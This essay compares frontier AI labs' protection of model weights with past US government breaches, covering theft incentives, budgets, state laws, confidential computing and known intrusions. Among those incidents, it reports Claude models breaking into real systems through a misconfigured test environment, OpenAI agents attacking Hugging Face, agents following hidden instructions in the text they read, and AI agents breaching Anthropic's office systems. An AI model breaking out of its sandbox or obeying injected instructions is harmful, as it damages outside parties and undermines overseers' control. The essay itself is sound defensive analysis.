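### Whether cheaper substitutes make weights less tempting

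A state should be willing to pay for a theft if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the weights exceeds the cost. Suppose a copy is worth $200 million, roughly what Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. An OC4 operation, which RAND prices at up to $10 million, is then worth trying if it has more than a 5% chance of success. If a cheaper substitute provides most of the same benefit and the weights add only $20 million, the operation needs more than a 50% chance. An OC5 operation at $1 billion would not be worthwhile in either case.

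Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are good substitutes for stolen models. Banerjee doubts that other states would pay much for stolen weights if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best ones. A state that could wait that long would get a similar model free and without risk, and could then use distillation to narrow the gap in whatever skill it cares about.

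Brundage replied to this argument when it was made about DeepSeek's R1. He thought people overstated the impact of distillation, and noted that R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even supposing that DeepSeek had partly distilled it from them. He thought distillation would probably not be enough in some cases, and an attacker would still want the actual weights. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took a similar view in April 2026, writing that foreign copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He has an interest in playing down the copies, but his claim is plausible, because a student model trained on a sample of answers may not learn what the sample left out.

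Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls it part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. That seems right, since Chinese developers have also improved their own methods. Nobody has published an estimate of how large the gap would be without distillation.

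A thief inside a lab could also take a model the lab has not released. Banerjee thinks theft makes most sense in this case, especially if the model speeds up AI research. In his example, a lab has an unreleased model that makes its researchers five times as productive. A lagging country that stole it could do the same for its own researchers, which it could not do with any open-weight model.

The substitutes also depend partly on the labs' failure to stop distillation. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the agencies accuse of distilling Claude, all make leading open-weight models. If labs follow the advisory and get better at detecting suspicious accounts and degrading the answers sent to them, the copies may fall further behind, and stealing the real weights would become more attractive. For now the substitutes probably lower the incentive to steal weights, at least for companies that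 mainly want a good general-purpose model. They lower it much less for an intelligence service that wants a particular ability before anyone else has it.

### How quickly weights lose their value

The files hackers copied from OPM will be useful for decades. Fingerprints do not change, and a background file lists relatives, debts and old mistakes that an intelligence officer could exploit years later. A 25-year-old clerk whose file was copied in 2014 could be running a department in 2040.

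Weights lose their value much faster. As a rough guide, if the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a figure from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a developer could match a $200 million model for about $70 million a year later and $25 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. For ordinary uses, weights would lose value even faster if, as Banerjee supposes, a free model of similar quality appears within months. Insights vary more in how long they stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some give an advantage for only weeks, because a rival soon finds the same thing, while others might stay valuable for years.

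A model's short shelf life helps the defender, because a lab needs to protect each model for perhaps a year or two, while OPM had to protect its files for its employees' whole careers. It also makes a slow operation less rewarding. Attackers in RAND's OC4 category have up to a year, and the model that first attracted them may be out of date by the time they reach it.

Hackers who still have access when a lab finishes its next model can steal that one instead of the old one. Fast progress therefore gives them a reason to stay, as the OPM and SolarWinds hackers did. Staying gives defenders more chances to notice them, but the hackers in both those cases went undetected for months.

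### Models that could justify an OC5 operation

The case for a lower incentive assumes that a state wants a good model at a reasonable price. But some models may have abilities that a state would value like a weapon, and its incentive to steal those models could not be judged by the cost of training a replacement.

Anthropic's Mythos model is the obvious target. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in March 2026, before releasing the model, Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that it made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Agents running on Mythos could work on their own to break into company and government systems. Any foreign intelligence service could read in that report that a private company had a powerful, unreleased hacking tool on its servers. If a state thought such a tool could replace years of work by its own hackers, it might consider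 the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation reasonable.

For state hackers, ordinary access to a lab's models is a poor substitute for the weights. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, although one case of illicit distillation did involve them. The Russian group was using weaker models, and even there Anthropic detected it, cut it off and passed intelligence to the authorities. A lab can monitor use of its own servers, but a state that had the weights could remove the safeguards and work unobserved. The safeguards that prevent ordinary misuse of a dangerous model therefore make its weights more valuable to a state. A lab should keep those safeguards, but it should protect such a model better than its others.

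Open-weight models offer the same privacy and will presumably catch up in hacking ability too, which weakens the argument for an expensive theft if a state can wait. But a few months' lead might matter, for example because defenders are using the same model to find and fix the flaws that the state's hackers rely on. In that case, the weights' short shelf life gives the state a reason to spend heavily to get them at once, because most of their value is concentrated in that period.

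A state might not be able to steal a new model's weights immediately. The top-priority operations that RAND calls OC5 take up to several years, so a state that starts from nothing when it hears about the model will probably be late. A state that already has spies in the lab, or zero-days for the software the lab uses, would be much quicker. Today it might not need an OC5 operation, because a lab at or just below SL3 is vulnerable to routine state operations. If labs reach SL4, a state would have to decide whether the weights are worth one of its few top-priority operations.

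## Budgets, legal duties and government help

A lab would have to spend money and research time to reach SL4, and at present nobody can require it to do so. Agencies, by contrast, must follow detailed security rules and undergo yearly audits, but they depend on Congress for the money to comply.

### What each side can spend

Federal cybersecurity budgets are large in total, but OPM spent little on cybersecurity in the years before its breach. For fiscal year 2025, the White House asked Congress for about $13 billion for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon requested another $14.5 billion for its cyber activities, which include attacks on other countries' networks. OPM had spent $7 million a year, or about 33 cents for each person whose background file the hackers took. That was less than the $10 million budget that RAND assumes for one routine state operation (OC4). OPM spent far more on IT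 overall, but most of that money went to legacy systems.

Labs are much richer than government agencies. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in early May 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S1 opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO*. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the disclosure document that US companies need before they sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's review of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reported that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, ten times the 2025 cybersecurity request for all civilian agencies. But the company had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which will take up much of that cash.

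Anthropic's and OpenAI's security spending does not appear to be public. Companies usually include security in broader categories, such as research or administration, when they report to investors. At May's rate, one per cent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $470 million a year, or 67 times OPM's budget, but nobody outside the company knows whether it spends more or less than that. In the *Financial Times* story that Faisal summarises, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks of AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

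A large budget protects a lab less than it might seem to. Microsoft could outspend any agency on security, yet hackers still obtained the key they used to read State Department email. In 2024, RAND found that some of what a lab needs for the highest levels of security was not for sale. The biggest burden of good security also falls outside the security budget.

### The cost in research time

Brundage argues that security burdens a lab mainly by slowing people down. If a lab lets fewer employees access the weights, some of them will find it harder to contribute. If it divides knowledge about its models and methods into compartments, fewer people look at each research problem. Staff complain even about fairly standard measures, such as using a company phone, and a researcher who is annoyed enough can join a nearby competitor.

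How much a security slowdown matters depends on how far apart the competitors are. If the leading lab adopted measures that halved the speed of its research, after a year it would be six months behind where it would have been. That is more than the usual gap between leading American labs, so it would probably fall from first place to last. Measures that slowed research by 5% would set it back two or three weeks a year, which is less than most leads. Brundage thinks most single measures have modest effects but that adopting everything at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security bit by bit, as far as they think they can without falling too far behind.

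Tighter security inconveniences agency staff too. OPM's users presumably liked logging in with just a password. But the State Department has no competitors to lose business to if it makes its email more awkward to use. A lab does, which makes it harder to defend in this respect, and more money would not fix the problem because its competitors can spend money as well.

One way to improve security is to make it take less of employees' time. Single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many services, made companies safer and saved their staff trouble. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for similar tools for AI, because a company that develops one gets only part of the benefit. His priorities are software that lets employees query and adjust a model without being able to copy it, and confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted even while processing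 it. When he wrote in March 2025, confidential computing could not yet handle models as large as those companies sell.

The second is to impose the same burden on every competitor. A rule that slowed all American labs by 10% would not change their ranking, but it would help Chinese companies, which would not have to follow it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He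 called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

This is some evidence against the view that no lab will give up time for security unless its rivals do. It is also a bit surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the share-sale document that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in. The company also made the announcement less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when disappointing new investors would have been especially awkward.

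The delay was probably less of a setback than it sounds, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled its effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, partly because Anthropic's research and development continues while the big training run waits. Lifland suspected the model slightly understated the delay. His figure doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic might lose by launching six weeks late, which could matter more to the company.

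Outsiders also can't check what Anthropic would have done without the pause. On the forum LessWrong, under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. That seems to me a good reason to doubt outright deception, but it doesn't show how much the pause disrupted Anthropic's work.

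The pause is also weak evidence of how secure the weights will be in January. In the passage announcing it, Amodei set no security level that Anthropic had to reach before training could start. The pause lasts six weeks, while RAND thought the missing top-level defences might take five years. A lab can improve its security in six weeks by cutting the number of people with access or fixing known vulnerabilities, but it can't invent new hardware in that time.

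### Orders, audits and state laws

The main law on agencies' security is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protection that matches the harm a breach could do. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact and adopt a matching set of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An inspector general or outside auditor evaluates the agency's security every year, and the agency must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. Classified and military systems have separate rules that give the NSA a large role.

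CISA helps defend civilian agencies' networks and can also issue orders to those agencies, but not to private labs. On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds campaign became public, it told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products immediately.

FISMA did not prevent the OPM breach. In November 2014, the agency's inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for a security authorisation that year were running without a valid one, and recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running. By then the hackers had already taken the background files, but not the personnel records or, apparently, the fingerprints. Shutting down the unauthorised systems might not have prevented these later thefts, since the intruder had other ways around the network. But the inspector general could only make recommendations, and the director resigned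 only after the breach became public.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, but the company decides how strong that protection should be. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and the Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

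| Rule | Who must follow it | Main demands | Minimum strength of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Federal agencies | Security programme, yearly evaluation, reports to Congress | Yes, through the standard sets of controls |
| CISA directives | Civilian federal agencies | Particular fixes, often by a deadline | Yes, for the flaw in question |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework that the company must follow; incident reports within 15 days | No |
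| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| A lab's own policies | The lab that wrote them | Whatever the lab chooses | Only what the lab promises, and it can revise the promise |

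So a lab could publish a framework that makes no attempt to stop state hackers, follow it and comply with the California law. An audit might catch a lab that breaks its promises, but it wouldn't require the lab to promise more. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every 11 minutes at its May revenue rate.

SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would probably not qualify. A proposal for AI rules that Anthropic (2026) published in June counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would be a clear improvement, though labs could still report only the thefts they noticed.

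Ordinary liability law might do more to set a minimum standard. Amodei wants any federal law to leave it intact, so that a company that fails to take reasonable care is still liable for the harm even if it followed every AI rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. It gives labs particularly little reason to guard against state theft, because a victim would have to learn that stolen weights caused the harm and then trace them to the lab.

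Some proposals would go further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes letting companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and require safeguards at each level, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block a lab from training a model or using it internally if the model poses an unacceptable risk. Either proposal could give a lab a reason to meet a fixed security standard, but neither is law.

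### Help from the government

Agencies get help along with their orders. CISA provides them with monitoring tools, and US-CERT gave OPM its first warning in 2014. Labs get some help too, such as the advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI, but much of the rest is not public. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House has also announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but is not publishing it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Such evaluations would help officials decide which weights most need protection, but would not protect the weights themselves.

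Labs can hire some of the government's expertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes recruitment by OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. Former officers know from experience how foreign services work, but they no longer have their old agency's current intelligence or legal powers.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies. The incentives support their argument, since a lab that loses its weights to a state bears only part of the damage. The government's own breaches are a weaker objection than they seem, because a lab would want help from the people who defend classified networks, and none of the four well-documented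 thefts is known to have reached a classified network.

### How strong the labs' defences are now

The *Financial Times* ratings of 4 December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and cover every physical and digital route to the weights. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". OPM before its breach would surely have rated lower, since a stolen password was enough to get in. The labs are probably better defended than the worst of the breached agencies, but that is little reassurance because a state might put far more effort into targeting them.

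Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is fair. An outsider can miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed defences, so the lack of access makes the rating less reliable but doesn't suggest that the true level is higher.

Anthropic's own August risk report matters more, because the company had full access to its systems and an incentive to look good. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put both sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-days out of scope, and said it was investing heavily to improve. A state that relies on known flaws or stolen passwords might still fail. But RAND expects routine operations by leading states to be better than that, so the admission fits a rating of about SL3 and is hard to reconcile with SL4.

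Recent incidents suggest weaknesses in the labs' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company began the model's limited release. The group reached the model rather than its weights, but the route was much like the contractor's login at OPM. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, that gave the models internet access. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026) treats that incident as evidence of deep flaws in the labs' cybersecurity practices. Labs may guard the servers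 that hold the weights much more carefully than test environments, but they evidently failed to control some outgoing connections that they meant to control.

The same August risk report also described an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. A rival can't distil a model that it can't query, and Banerjee thought unreleased models that speed up research were the most worth stealing. Anthropic was therefore using such a model every day behind defences that, by its own account, were not built to stop a state with new zero-days.

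## Old systems, network size and copies of the weights

The number of machines and people that can read the asset hackers want is a better measure of exposure than the age of an organization's computers or the size of its staff. Labs have a real advantage over agencies on this measure, though they have only partly used it. They are also young companies with modern computers and fairly few employees, which would seem to make it harder for an intruder to get into the network and reach what is worth stealing. But the hackers who breached the State Department and the Treasury came in through modern products, and OPM was breached even though it was not a large agency.

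### Why old government systems are hard to protect

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), its latest review of ageing federal systems, covers 69 old systems that 24 agencies said they most needed to replace. Auditors scored each one on 16 attributes, such as age, running costs and whether the maker still supported it. The 11 worst were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had security flaws that the agencies knew about. The oldest belongs to the Defense Department, which had no plan to replace it.

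Encryption is one example of why such systems are hard to fix. An old COBOL program usually expects each record in a fixed layout, such as nine characters for a Social Security number followed by thirty for a name. Encrypted data looks random and often takes up more space, so a program that finds it where a name should be will fail. To encrypt the file, someone has to find and change every program that reads it, and fewer and fewer programmers know COBOL. Newer mainframes can encrypt whole files without changes to the programs, but an intruder who has logged in as a legitimate user still sees the plain text.

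Patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws, depends on the maker still producing those fixes. The Environmental Protection Agency has a 51-year-old system on obsolete hardware, and GAO found that the agency cannot remove some of the system's known flaws without modernising it. Even when a fix exists, staff may hesitate to install it on a tax collection system that nobody fully understands. Strong login is also hard to add to old systems, because many old programs keep their own list of names and short passwords and cannot require a second proof of identity. An agency can put a modern login page in front of these programs, which helps unless an intruder finds a way around it.

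Age helps the defender slightly, because outsiders may not know how an old system works. The OPM hackers first stole documents about the background-file systems, which presumably slowed them down a little.

Agencies are replacing these systems slowly. By February 2025 they had finished three of the ten most urgent cases that GAO named in 2019, including one at OPM (FedScoop, 2025). The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running existing systems. By June 2025 a special fund for modernisation had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). That is about 1% of one year's IT spending.

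OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so neither has to maintain a 1970s mainframe. An agency that wants a second login factor may have to rebuild a program first, whereas a lab can mostly switch it on. That advantage would have helped against the intruder who entered OPM with a contractor's password, but it would have done little for the Treasury. The Treasury owns two of GAO's 11 worst systems, aged 59 and 51, but hackers entered through a current support tool.

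### The weak points of a modern lab

A lab's software is new, but other people wrote most of it. Its engineers use thousands of free code packages that strangers maintain, chips that come with their own complicated software, and computers rented from several cloud companies, and they change all of this constantly. Unlike old systems, whose known flaws can't be fixed, these new systems have flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

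AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, make this harder. An agent that can read an employee's mail and run commands may follow instructions that outsiders have hidden in the text it reads. Agents also need connections to other systems to be useful. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that researchers at Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately were still open. The researchers did not break into Anthropic, but labs use agents about as heavily as anyone, so they probably run a lot of this software.

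Attackers also move quickly once a flaw is public. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites a CrowdStrike figure that attackers exploit 88% of known flaws within two days. This presumably covers only flaws that someone attacks, since most published flaws are never used. Even so, a company that installs fixes once a week would often be too late. The same newsletter reports that, during tests, Claude models broke into three organisations through weak passwords and exposed connection points, which can exist on a network of any age.

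### Counting people and machines

OPM had around 5,000 employees when hackers took nearly everything worth taking from it. Anthropic is a similar size, with about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The State Department has roughly 75,000 staff and more than 270 diplomatic posts abroad, while Anthropic has offices in a modest number of cities. Neither publishes a count of its devices, but at one laptop and one phone per person, State would have about 150,000 and Anthropic about 10,600.

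Having fewer employees barely helps to keep intruders out. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of falling for a well-made fake email. The chance that at least one of them does is 63% with 100 employees and over 99% with 500. Anthropic and the State Department both employ far more people than an attacker would need to try.

Comparing labs and agencies by headcount also leaves out servers. A lab that used a million AI chips, with eight to a server, would have 125,000 servers, more than ten times its number of laptops and phones. If it kept readable weights on a large share of those servers, attackers could steal them from more machines than its headcount would suggest.

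The number of these people and machines that can read what the attacker wants matters more. An agency can't make that number very low, because its secrets are documents, which are useful only when someone reads them. Background investigators have to read applicants' files to judge them, so OPM had to give many investigators, including a contractor's staff, access to files. Diplomats have to read their own email. Anyone who takes over one of these accounts can read whatever its owner can, and can usually save a copy.

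Nobody needs to read weights in this way. A person would learn almost nothing from looking through a trillion numbers, and customers only want the answers that a program calculates from them. RAND, like Brundage, notes that most of a lab's staff don't need the full file either. A lab can therefore put the weights behind a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for sending the file.

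The table shows roughly how far this can go for the main jobs in a lab.

| Job | What it does with the weights | Would a narrow interface be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Calculates with them | Yes |
| Testing a model before release | Calculates with them, sometimes with safeguards off | Yes |
| Further training | Changes them and saves a new version | Mostly: the training program needs the file, but the engineer does not |
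| Making the model run faster on a new chip | Converts the file to another format | Partly: engineers can do much of the work on a dummy file of the same shape |
| Studying how the model works inside | Reads large amounts of intermediate results, and sometimes the weights | Partly |
| Opening another data centre | Copies the whole file | No, though the copy can travel encrypted |

Research on a model's internals is the hardest case, because the researchers want to examine what the interface is supposed to hide. But these researchers are a small part of a lab's staff and could work on a separate, isolated network, as RAND recommends for training and research.

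### What the Microsoft key shows about narrow interfaces

Companies that issue the certificates behind secure websites have protected their most important keys like this for decades. They keep each root signing key, on which their other keys depend, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates the key, stores it and signs whatever an authorised program submits, but offers no ordinary way to extract the key in readable form. An intruder who takes over the attached computer can request signatures for as long as the break-in lasts, but can't take the key to use elsewhere. Similarly, an intruder at an AI lab with this kind of protection could query the model until the lab noticed, but couldn't copy its weights.

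The theft of Microsoft's signing key suggests that a rich, modern company that certainly knew about hardware modules had not protected a very important key as strictly as it could have, rather than that the modules are ineffective. Microsoft's first explanation was a leaked crash dump, which could have contained the key only if the key had been in the memory of an ordinary computer, outside any such module. A lab could fail in the same way by guarding one copy of its weights well and forgetting another.

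A leading model is harder to secure than a signing module, which is a small device that does one simple calculation and rarely changes. The model needs many chips working together, and engineers keep changing the software on them to make answers cheaper. More code means more possible flaws, and frequent changes introduce new ones.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

RAND's most urgent advice in 2024 followed from the same idea. RAND told labs to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access the weights, and harden the interfaces so that nobody could use them to extract the weights. It thought labs could do most of this within about a year, and said none of its urgent measures was yet fully in place across the industry.

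The known leaks of weights support the advice. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved state hackers. In both cases, the company had given outsiders whole copies, and it took only one careless or disloyal person to leak them.

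The risk of theft rises with the number of servers that hold readable weights. If each server independently has a one in a thousand chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that an attacker gets a copy that year is about 1% with 10 servers, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

Servers are not independent in practice, because a lab usually runs the same software on all of them. Hackers who can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on the rest, and the same fix protects them all. Having more servers therefore adds less to the risk from remote hackers than the calculation implies. It adds much more to the risk from someone who needs physical access, because each additional building has its own technicians, guards and deliveries.

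### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to make the number of servers matter less by ensuring that a server can use the weights while its owner and administrators can't read them. It works roughly as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before it sends them to a data centre.
2. When a server there starts up, its chip measures the software that the server has loaded, and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
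3. The lab's key service compares the measurement with a list of software that the lab has approved.
4. If they match, the key service sends the decryption key to a protected part of the chip, and only that part ever holds the weights in readable form.

Someone who copies the server's disk gets only encrypted data. If an administrator swaps in altered software, its measurement changes and the server doesn't receive the decryption key. RAND found a strong industry consensus for adopting this protection, but considered it harder to implement than its other urgent recommendations.

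The protection has several gaps. The approved software has to work with the readable weights, so a flaw in it can still expose them. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips by attaching equipment to the memory, and chip makers often say their products are not meant to withstand this. The largest commercial models have also been hard to protect because they are spread across many chips. Nvidia has since announced hardware that extends the protection to a full rack of chips, but labs will take years to replace their existing ones.

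A lab that encrypts its weights perfectly only has to guard a small decryption key in a few places, instead of an enormous file in many. This is an improvement, because the lab can keep the key in an ordinary hardware security module. But if the lab managed its keys as Microsoft managed its own, it would be less secure than it thought, since a thief who stole the key would only need to copy the encrypted weights from the least protected data centre.

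### Weights in other companies' data centres

The weights of a popular model can't be kept in one place. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude from their own data centres around the world, so copies of its weights are presumably in many buildings that Anthropic doesn't own. Augment's investor newsletter *Anthropic's S-1* also describes a reported contract, made public through a SpaceX filing, for Anthropic to buy $1.25 billion of computing a month from xAI, a direct competitor. The newsletter doesn't say what Anthropic runs there, but if it runs its own models, Claude's weights are in memory on a competitor's machines.

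In November 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic's arrangements with cloud companies broke its own safety policy. The policy at the time required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it counted corporate espionage teams among those attackers. The critic reasoned that a senior executive at Amazon or Google could send such a team to the servers, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights without much difficulty. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three cloud companies would try this within a year. He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, but he thought it should follow its published commitments as written.

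Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied the same standard in its partners' data centres as everywhere else, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague instead cited the policy's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders", which he read as including anyone at a partner company with authorised access to the weights. He thought there were fewer such people outside Anthropic than inside it. On his reading, the policy did cover partner staff who could get at the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details. He also promised to push for clearer wording.

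Another commenter defended the cloud companies. Amazon's server design gives no employee a way to look at customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that such designs have often failed once someone could work on the hardware undisturbed. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand this, and that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

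The critic seems right about the wording, since few readers would guess that an "insider" at Anthropic might work for Google. Who is right about the servers depends on protections that Anthropic won't describe. The dispute matters less for theft by a state, because the same policy excluded states that target Anthropic with new methods of attack or by recruiting insiders. Both sides could therefore agree that Anthropic had not promised to stop a foreign intelligence service that gets its own person into a partner's data centre.

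Partners can also make the weights safer. Amazon and Google have defended large data centres against state hackers for much longer than any AI company has existed, and a lab that moved its weights into its own new buildings might well protect them less. But the weights are only as safe as they are with the weakest partner, and one of the partners is Microsoft, which lost the signing key.

### Three intrusions at labs

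Three publicly known intrusions give some idea of how far outsiders have got. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. People outside OpenAI have no way to check that belief. The incident stayed out of the news for over a year, so other intrusions may also have gone unreported.

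The group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 gained much less than the OPM hackers, who used a similar route. The OPM hackers copied files, while this group could query the model, which Anthropic could stop by closing the access. The group is not known to have taken anything it could run on its own computers. The breach was still a serious failure, because Anthropic had restricted the model due to its hacking ability.

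The most informative case is from October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's internal systems under a programme that invites outside researchers to look for flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT work, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. They also reached some customers' contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s account. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights.

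Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. If so, the lab's own defences withstood attack much better than its suppliers' products, which matches the pattern in the agency breaches. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, called supplier risk common and difficult but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

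The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Both have a financial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic was about to sell shares. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. OPM's second intruder, by comparison, had access for more than eleven months.

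The test is weak evidence that the weights were out of reach. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it had no reason to continue from the office systems to the model servers. A state that got as far would read the messages, learn who administers which systems, and keep going. The test does show that a company a few months old could get into the office network, which holds many algorithmic insights, in less than a day. On RAND's scale, that effort is far below a routine state operation.

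The insights can also spread quickly once they leak. When source code for Anthropic's coding agent leaked in spring 2026, copies spread widely on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to Digital Applied, a technology vendor. Anthropic had no practical way to get the code back.

### Whether AI flaw-finding helps the lab or the intruder

Cathedral's agents did in hours what would probably have taken human testers much longer, and AI is improving quickly at finding flaws in software. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after trying Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Labs run the same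 browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so each repair leaves states with one fewer flaw to use against labs.

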